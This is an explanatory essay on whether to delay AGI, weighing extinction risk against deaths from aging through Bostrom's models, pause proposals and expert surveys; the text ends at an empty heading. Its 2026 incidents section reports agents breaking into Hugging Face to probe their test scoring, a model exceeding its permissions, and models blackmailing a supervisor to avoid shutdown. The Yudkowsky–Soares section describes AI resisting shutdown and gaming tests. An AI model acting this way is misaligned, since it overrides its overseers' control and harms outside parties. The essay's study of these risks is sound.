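# Should AGI Be Delayed? Extinction Risk Against the Chance to Defeat Aging

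## What a pause would be, and what each side fears losing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers, including people at those companies, think it might kill everyone. Some, including some of the same people, think it might end the diseases that will otherwise kill nearly everyone now alive. Delaying AGI might make extinction less likely, but it would also postpone any cures, and people would die in the meantime. Whether to delay, and for how long, depends on how the reduction in extinction risk compares with those deaths.

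Superintelligence goes a step further than AGI and means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Writers define both terms in different ways and often use them interchangeably. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom declines to define either one precisely, saying his reasoning doesn't depend on where the line falls. That is reasonable for an argument, but a law needs a precise definition. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. The progressive news site Common Dreams, in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, gives a narrower wording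 that requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both wordings also cover any AI able to disempower humanity. The first would permanently ban a machine exactly as good as a person, while the second might allow it with federal approval.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Most fears that AI will kill everyone begin with a failure of alignment, though people could also misuse a system that does what they ask. Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as survivors living under a regime they can never remove. Bostrom's simplest model considers only extinction risk and assumes that a failed launch kills everyone at once.

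### The deaths that go on during a delay

Bostrom says about 170,000 people die every day. He cites no source, so this is best read as a round figure. It amounts to about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.76% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. The percentage is the more useful form because it gives the average mortality hazard, which is the chance that a living person dies within the year.

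Aging doesn't cause all of these deaths. We can roughly bound its share by asking how many people would still die if everyone had a young adult's risk of death, which is what defeating aging usually means in this debate. Bostrom puts that risk at 0.05–0.08% a year for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries. At 0.07%, about 5.7 million people would die each year instead of 62 million. Aging therefore causes at most about nine in ten deaths. Its true share is lower, because the avoided deaths would include those of newborns, women in childbirth, and people with infections that ordinary medicine already prevents in richer places.

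On these numbers, a year of delay could lead to up to 62 million deaths, and a 90-day delay to about 15 million. The figures assume that AGI would lead to a cure for aging and that nobody would have found one without it. A lag between AGI and the cure would change who dies because of the delay, but it would have much less effect on how many. If doctors needed ten years after AGI to develop the treatments and get them to everyone, a one-year delay would move the whole schedule back by a year, and the people who lost their lives to it would be those who die in the eleventh year rather than those who die in the first.

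Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later (Amodei, 2026). He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but in the same essay he asks the industry to slow down.

The loss that he and others fear on the other side, human extinction, is larger and less certain. It would kill all 8.2 billion people at once, about 130 years' worth of deaths at the present rate, and no one would be born after them. On a crude calculation that counts only the deaths of people now alive and assumes the cure is certain, a year of delay prevents more expected deaths than it causes if it lowers the extinction risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Much of the dispute is about what this calculation leaves out: the people who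 would never be born, the years of life each survivor would gain, and the doubt about the cure.

### Proposals that share a name

A pause is a deliberate halt to training or deploying the most capable AI systems, for a fixed or open-ended period. AGI is delayed if it arrives later than it otherwise would, whether because of a pause, regulation or slower investment. People who say they favor a pause can mean very different things, so support for one version is poor evidence of support for another.

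People may disagree about what a pause should stop. Halting training, the computation that produces a model, stops capabilities from growing in the usual way. Halting deployment lets developers build the system but not use it. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom prefers this second kind of halt, with developers reaching AGI quickly and then waiting briefly before full deployment. A waiting period that Amodei floated in November 2026 falls somewhere between the two. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The proposal is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A ban on public release alone wouldn't prevent this, because the work happens inside the company.

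Proposed pauses also differ in length. The best-known proposal, from 2023, was for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long wait. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced development only until a new federal agency had its rules in place.

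Some pauses begin or end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describes one such scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers learn of the failure and pause as well. Work resumes once adequate precautions are in place. Under this scheme, developers may continue unless a model fails, whereas a prohibition "until shown safe" stops them until there is proof of safety.

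The two defaults differ most when the tests are poor. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in November 2026 that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, Common Dreams reported. Without reliable tests, development continues under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, whereas a prohibition keeps it stopped, possibly for decades, while the deaths counted above continue.

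Pauses also differ in whom they bind. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had voluntarily delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Sanders and Casar instead propose a national ban, with up to 20 years in prison for violators and what they call a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Governments have already forced smaller halts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls. A national law can take effect without other countries' consent, but it would not bind foreign developers. A treaty could, if their governments sign. Sanders and Casar would start with the national ban and make international agreements a goal of American policy.

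### The public dispute since 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on. Amodei says the idea made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk, though he doesn't estimate by how much. He is well placed to judge the research, but he also runs one of the companies that a pause would bind.

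Calls for a halt became stronger in 2025. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement asks for more than the 2023 letter, which proposed a six-month pause. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

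Bostrom's working paper of early 2026 was partly a reply to the book. He writes that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects other writers' comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to pull the trigger walks away healthy. He also finds that waiting can be justified under many assumptions, although the paper is sometimes read as a case only for speed. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, a limit that Bostrom states openly and leaves to other work to address.

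A statement called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026 with the signatures of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the count soon passed 1,200. The signatories said that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and strongly endorsed the request, likewise describes it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as preparation for future coordination. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the ability to slow down, but they don't show how many would use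 it today.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that week that AI companies' leaders increasingly thought progress might soon need to slow, but none thought their company could slow down alone. Two developments prompted Amodei's September essay, which proposed a way out. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their assigned task. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, so by the definitions above he was asking for a delay without a pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps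 to pace AI development* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needs pacing.

President Trump disagreed, telling the UN General Assembly later that month, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill the next day, with endorsements from several employees of AI companies. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the present course would most likely end in existential catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

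On November 30 both companies' leaders published again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, wanted to keep building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Casar replied to Amodei that systems too powerful for humans to control need to be banned. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thought nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it, because, he said, the one federal bill the company had backed contained none of these measures.

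A few days later, Mowshowitz found a gap in Amodei's position. A pause could be infeasible without being undesirable, and the worry about authoritarian states building AI first applies only to a pause that leaves them out. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Someone who would welcome it is worried about enforcement, while someone who wouldn't must think that the benefits of AI, or the prospects of building it safely, are good enough to go ahead even if everybody could stop.

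The losses from any delay begin on the date when AGI would otherwise arrive, and estimates of that date differ by decades. Amodei writes as though critical levels of capability are close enough that a year or two would matter. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 on its question about "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later median dates of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, in both cases assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The gap is partly due to different definitions, since the institute asked about AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest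 its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. At the present death rate, about 360 million people will die before October 2032 and about 1.4 billion before 2050, and deciding against a pause would save none of them if AGI comes no sooner than those dates.

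## The case for stopping until the risk is far lower

People who want a long halt to AI development can accept that many people will die during it and still favor it, because they expect an early launch of AGI to kill more. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most extreme version of this view. They think a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he confirmed that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying" and considers it the most likely outcome.

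The claim applies to present methods. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable to them, but they think humans are nowhere near solving it and probably wouldn't know if they had failed.

### The argument step by step

Developers train an AI system by running a program that repeatedly makes small changes to billions of numbers in a network, each time in the direction that improves the network's output on the training tasks. Nobody writes the system's goals into it, and nobody can yet reliably read them off the finished numbers. A goal here is whatever a system's actions steer toward across many situations, whether or not it has feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that companies grow AI instead of building it. One consequence,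 according to the summary of their book in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), is that engineers can't inspect the system's plans.

Training selects for behavior, and different goals can produce the same behavior during training. A system that aims to give true answers and one that aims to please its graders will give mostly the same answers until the graders prefer a false one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar provides energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that provide none. By analogy, a system that behaved well in training might behave very differently once it had options it lacked in training.

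An AI with the wrong goal could be deadly without being hostile. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more energy and computers, and with nobody able to switch the system off. People use resources that the system could use, and they might try to shut it down or build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the system to kill people if human survival counts for little in its goals and it is far better than humans at planning, persuasion and engineering. They see no reason why AI capability should level off near the human level.

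Engineers normally learn from disasters. Investigators found out why early aircraft crashed, and later aircraft were safer. But a failure by an AI system that can outplan its operators might leave no one alive to investigate. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* that researchers must succeed "on the first critical try." They accept that developers can fail many times with weaker systems and learn from it, but they doubt that the lessons will carry over to the first system able to kill everyone, because it will differ from its predecessors in the very way that makes it dangerous. It might also recognize tests and behave well until it no longer had to.

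AI companies hope to close this gap by having AI systems do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that could solve a problem the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous. Researchers also have no set of correct answers to train it on and no way to check whether a proposed solution works. The book's website compares them to alchemists, who couldn't tell whether they knew how to make gold or only felt that they did. The comparison is least convincing where a solution is much easier to check than to find, as it often is in mathematics and programming. One of the main disagreements between MIRI and the companies is whether alignment resembles those fields.

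Critics dispute several of these steps. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that predictions of doom are not. Her complaint applies well to the last part of the argument, because researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence would defeat every attempt to correct it without building one. They can, however, test whether training produces unintended goals. Huntington (2026), reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a family medicine journal, notes that the book relies on storytelling, analogies and fables. An analogy with evolution can make a failure plausible without showing how probable it is.

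Others doubt that software could kill everybody. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that an AI could trick people into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks such a project would more likely fail, because so many physical steps have to succeed in the right order. Otherwise, he said, designing drugs would be easy. A superintelligence would by definition be better at biology than Xing, which weakens his objection. But it would still need laboratories, materials and time for experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that it would get them before anyone stopped it.

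Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the takeover risk overblown and calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). His concern is a reason against a halt that would leave a few companies or governments in charge of the only advanced systems.

### Calls that need only a moderate risk

A person can reject much of this argument and still want a halt. If launching AGI soon carries a 10% extinction risk, the expected loss is 820 million lives, about as many as die in 13 years at the present rate. On the previous section's crude count of deaths among people now alive, a halt that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile if it lasted up to about 13 years.

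Supporters of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, announced in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, need not think extinction is likely. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably." Its preamble, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security alongside extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety, the signatories included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. In the organizers' own polling, 64% of respondents agreed and 5% supported the status quo.

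PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, similarly wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Both proposals put the burden of proof on developers. The halt would continue as long as its opponents hadn't convinced most scientists, even if they were right about the risk.

Neither proposal gives a number for "safely," though the number would affect how long the halt lasts. Once the remaining risk falls below about 0.76%, another year of waiting would do more harm than good on the crude count, even if it removed all of the risk. A government that waited until the risk was one in ten thousand would need a further reason, such as the value of future generations. Many supporters have such a reason, but some people who would back a short halt do not.

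### What can and cannot be undone

Advocates often argue that a government can lift a pause on AI if it later finds the danger was exaggerated, while extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open. This benefit exists only when waiting reveals something that could change the decision.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that launching AGI is equally likely to carry a 20% extinction risk or none, and nobody yet knows which. Launching now would cause 820 million expected deaths. Five years of research would settle the question, but 310 million people would die in that time from causes that AGI would have ended. If AGI proves safe, developers launch it. If it proves dangerous, they spend another ten years removing the risk while 620 million more people die. There is a 50% chance they need the second delay, so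 pausing leads to 620 million expected deaths, 200 million fewer than launching now. If the five years taught researchers nothing and developers then launched anyway, expected deaths would rise to about 1.1 billion. The pause therefore has to produce knowledge, and how quickly safety research can do that is a separate question.

A pause can be lifted, but that won't bring back the people who died during it. An 80-year-old woman who dies during the pause, and who would have lived to receive treatments for aging without it, loses everything that a person killed by AI loses.

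Some of the asymmetry remains despite this reply. The deaths caused by delay accumulate at about 0.76% of the population a year, so a government that sees the pause isn't working can end it and limit the damage, whereas extinction would happen all at once and leave no one to respond. But this advantage depends on governments actually changing course, and a pause backed by strong institutions might be hard to end. Extinction also prevents all later generations from being born, which is a further loss if possible people count. For someone who cares only about people now alive, both delay and extinction involve irreversible losses, and the comparison depends on how many people would die and how much people would learn from a pause.

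### How large experts think the risk is

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the researchers removed people invited by mistake.

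The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 10%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 18.3%. When the researchers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The survey before it, described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The median on the main question was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer these questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10%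 or more rises from somewhat under half to just over half.

Scher told TVW that the median view among the researchers surveyed was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all." That overstates the result, because the question also covers permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. The figure for extinction alone can't be higher and could be much lower.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 results as alarmist. It discussed them in the context of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Critics of the movement think this focus distracts from harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that each respondent who finished the survey considered outcomes like extinction in two different ways,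 and that four differently worded questions produced similar median answers in 2023, 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on the wording of one question. Still, worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and the whole profession may be wrong.

Other recent panels have asked about outcomes that fall short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gave its expert panel two scenarios. AI remains a capable assistant in the slow one and matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 in the rapid one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, as Alliancy reported in *L'IA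 menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

| Panel | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024, as reported by Portfolio | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, at some point by 2100 | Median expert 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | Catastrophe, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
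| Cybernews, October 2026, as reported by Alliancy | Catastrophe caused by AI this century | Over 40% of researchers gave at least 10% |

The forecasting institute's figures, the most useful here, imply an extinction risk of at most 10% this century even with rapid progress, since a disaster can kill a tenth of humanity without killing everyone. The 272 experts' answers are weak evidence about extinction because a cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone.

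Individuals have given higher figures. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, then put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). These people know the systems well, but they spoke up during a week of alarm, when colleagues who thought the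 risk was tiny had less reason to do so.

No one has launched a superintelligence before, so none of these numbers is a measured frequency, and nobody has a record of forecasting the result. According to International Business Times Australia, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, said that 10% within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate" but also that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Repeating a number doesn't make it better evidence, and researchers who put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models warned in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) that the answers probably echoed published expert polls.

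The surveys are also a limited guide to whether to pause, because forecasts already include the precautions that forecasters expect. Some members of the forecasting institute's panel gave low numbers because they thought smaller disasters would prompt protective rules first. Someone could therefore give a low figure because they expect governments to slow AI down. The surveys estimate the size of the risk, but the value of a pause depends on how much of that risk it would remove.

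The surveys show that worry about extinction extends beyond a fringe, but they don't show that researchers want a halt. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 34% of the AI Impacts respondents said a faster global pace would make them most optimistic, 34% said a slower one and 29% said the current one. In the small Cybernews poll two years later, nearly 40% wanted slower progress and 15.7% a temporary pause. When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as their main one. Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most are not worried about it. A researcher who worries mostly about disinformation can still believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe.

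### The incidents of 2026

Until this year, pause advocates relied mostly on theory and laboratory simulations, such as tests in which models tried to blackmail a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test without the researchers' knowledge. Hundreds of agents had worked together to reach the open internet, according to Insider.gr's Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article. Other developers soon disclosed similar cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged in its August investigation that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them.

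In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. In the company's tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions.

Pause advocates see these events as confirmation that current training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack another company, and METR's finding fits the claim that training systems on scores can make them pursue scores. The number of agents involved also makes a single freak error a less likely explanation.

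The same events can be read as contained failures. Nobody died, OpenAI stopped the agents, outside investigators published what had happened, and developers learned about gaps in their testing that they could close. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, which is what internal tests are for. On this reading, ordinary trial and correction worked on AI in 2026, including the decision to hold back a valuable product.

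That description is fair for GPT-6.1 Astra but too generous for the Hugging Face attack. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until July 20. The damage stayed limited because the agents had a limited goal, and OpenAI's safeguards did little to contain it. A week's delay in noticing did no lasting harm here, but it could be fatal with a system that was trying to escape permanently.

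Neither reading settles whether people could recover from the first serious failure. Yudkowsky and Soares can grant that people recovered from every failure of 2026, because they expect recovery to be possible until a system becomes capable enough to prevent it. Their view is therefore hard to refute with recoveries from failures of present systems. Developers who think the lessons will carry over to more capable systems hold a view that is hard to confirm, because their evidence comes only from systems that people could still stop.

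### Their answer about aging

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery assumes that the surgery has a fair chance of success. Yudkowsky and Soares think it has almost none, and if they are right, delay loses far fewer lives. People who die of old age during a pause lose the cure only if AGI would otherwise have delivered it. At a 95% extinction risk, a launch would have had only a 5% chance of saving them, so a year of delay loses about 3 million expected lives instead of 62 million. On the crude count, the delay saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the extinction risk by about 0.04 percentage points. At a 10% risk, it would have to lower the risk by nearly 0.7 points.

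They also think people can have better medicine without superintelligence. On the book's website, they argue that if there were many more very intelligent people, science and medicine would advance faster. That could deliver many of the same benefits without the danger, so there would be much less reason to rush. They would also allow some narrow AI for biotechnology.

They also see enhanced human intelligence as the most promising route to safe superintelligence. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein could notice their own errors and recognize when an alignment idea would fail. Such people would start with ordinary human motives, which AI systems lack. The methods they mention include selecting or editing embryos, editing genes in adult brains and connecting brains to computers. They say it is very uncertain whether any of this would work, and they want governments to explore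 other approaches too. They acknowledge that a group of enhanced people might seize power, but think slow enhancement, careful selection and good institutions could manage that risk.

The halt has to come first because Yudkowsky and Soares don't think enhanced researchers could win a race against AI companies. They say the work might take "a significant number of years or decades," and children born from selected or edited embryos would need about twenty years to grow up before they could begin. A thirty-year halt would mean nearly 1.9 billion deaths at the present rate, and on the crude count it would have to remove more than 20 percentage points of extinction risk to be worth it. That requirement is easy to accept at Soares' estimate of the danger, but a halt couldn't meet it at the survey median of 10% unless future generations count or medicine greatly reduces the deaths in the meantime.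 A 70-year-old would probably die before such a halt ended, but if Soares is right, an early launch would kill that person sooner.

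## The case against delay: everyone alive is already dying

Someone who would die during a long halt has a reason to want AGI sooner. Opponents of delay think nearly everyone is in the same position, though some have more time left than others. Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 years left. Without a major advance in medicine, almost nobody alive today will live another hundred years.

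On this view, both building AGI soon and delaying it are dangerous. If AGI would have ended most deaths from disease and aging, the people who die because it came late are victims of the delay, though nobody will be able to name them. Bostrom imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that an Alzheimer's patient has lost and destroying every tumor without the side effects of chemotherapy. He also expects superintelligence to help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. He thinks these dangers are growing, and a long delay would leave people exposed to them.

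Opponents of delay can accept that AI might kill everyone. In their calculations, they mostly assume that AGI would produce medicine to defeat aging, and they estimate how much extinction risk that medicine would be worth.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and several other writers have compared building AGI to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, a player who pulls the trigger has about a 17% chance of dying. Bostrom instead compares it to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health.

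Taking a 17% risk of death is absurd for the roulette player, who gives up nothing by refusing, but it might be a good bet for the patient. If AGI is like the operation, a high chance of death isn't enough to rule it out, because we also need to know how long the patient would live otherwise and what success would bring. Bostrom's comparison is a fair correction to anyone who argues from the probability of extinction alone.

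But the surgery analogy makes the decision look more urgent than it is for most people, who have decades left. A patient with a disease that will kill in 40 years would usually wait if surgeons were getting better, and Bostrom lists the prospect of a more skillful surgeon among the things to consider. For a decision about the coming year, a frail 90-year-old is closer to the heart patient, while a healthy 20-year-old is closer to the roulette player, since a 20-year-old who refuses has about a 0.07% chance of dying before they can choose again.

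Surgeons also know roughly how dangerous a bypass is, because they have performed it many times. AGI would be a first attempt that puts everyone at risk at once, and experts' estimates of that risk range from negligible to nearly certain. Russian roulette is no better a comparison, because its odds are known and it endangers only one person.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom turns the comparison into a calculation that he calls a go/no-go model. It has only two options. Either nobody ever launches superintelligence, and the average person lives another 40 years, or developers launch it immediately, with a probability x that everyone dies at once. If the launch succeeds, the average person lives another 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

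(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. At a 95% risk, launching gives people an expected 70 years, against 40 without it. At 99% it gives them only 14.

The 40-year figure is the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, and the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400-year figure assumes that people keep a healthy young adult's risk of death, about 0.07% a year. When the yearly risk of an event is constant, the average wait for it is one divided by the risk, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a particular number on a die. One divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. Half of all people would die within about 970 years, but a minority of extremely long lives raises the average. Most deaths at age 20 to 25 have external causes, such as accidents. Bostrom considers his figure conservative because superintelligence might prevent many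 of those deaths too.

The threshold hardly depends on exactly how long people would live without aging. An additional 0.1% chance each year of another catastrophe killing everyone would cut the 1,400 years to about 590 but lower the threshold only to about 93%. The threshold depends much more on whether AGI defeats aging at all. If AGI added just 20 years, giving people 60 more years instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if the extinction risk from AGI were below 33%.

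Bostrom also allows for life after AGI being better as well as longer. He counts quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year by how good it is. In general, the threshold is 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly mortality hazards before and after AGI, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. His results, in the version of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, are these:

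| Life expectancy after AGI | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These figures are averages, and people with fewer years left have less to lose. If AGI added 20 years to everyone's life, a 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain from a launch only if the extinction risk were below 25%. For an 80-year-old with nine years left, the limit would be about 69%.

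A 1,400-year life is such a large benefit that even a slim chance of it can justify an enormous risk. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has a 1% chance of bringing the long life and otherwise changes nothing. Survivors would then live about 54 more years on average, and launching would raise life expectancy at any extinction risk up to 25%. Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk everyone's life on an elixir, if they had thought it had a 1% chance of working. When the benefit is this speculative, a calculated gain in life expectancy is weak evidence that the risk is wise.

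The 97% calculation compares launching now with never launching. It leaves out launching later, which can be better even when today's risk is far below 97%. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the risk is 50% today and that ten years of research would bring it down to 10%. Launching today gives people a life expectancy of 700 years. If developers wait, about 8% of people die in the meantime, but the rest have a 90% chance of the long life, and life expectancy rises to about 1,170 years.

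The go/no-go model therefore counts against a permanent ban, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, but has little bearing on a pause. Its mortality figures are also suitable only for choosing between now and never. The model assumes a constant risk of death, which must be 2.5% a year to give people an average of 40 more years. That is over three times the present death rate of 0.76%, because real people's risk is low when they are young and rises later. Using the constant rate to judge a short pause would greatly exaggerate the deaths. Bostrom then uses more elaborate models to examine how long to wait.

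In the paper, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. He calls this only "plausible" in the LessWrong version, and that weaker claim is easier to defend.

### Barnett's count of deaths during a pause

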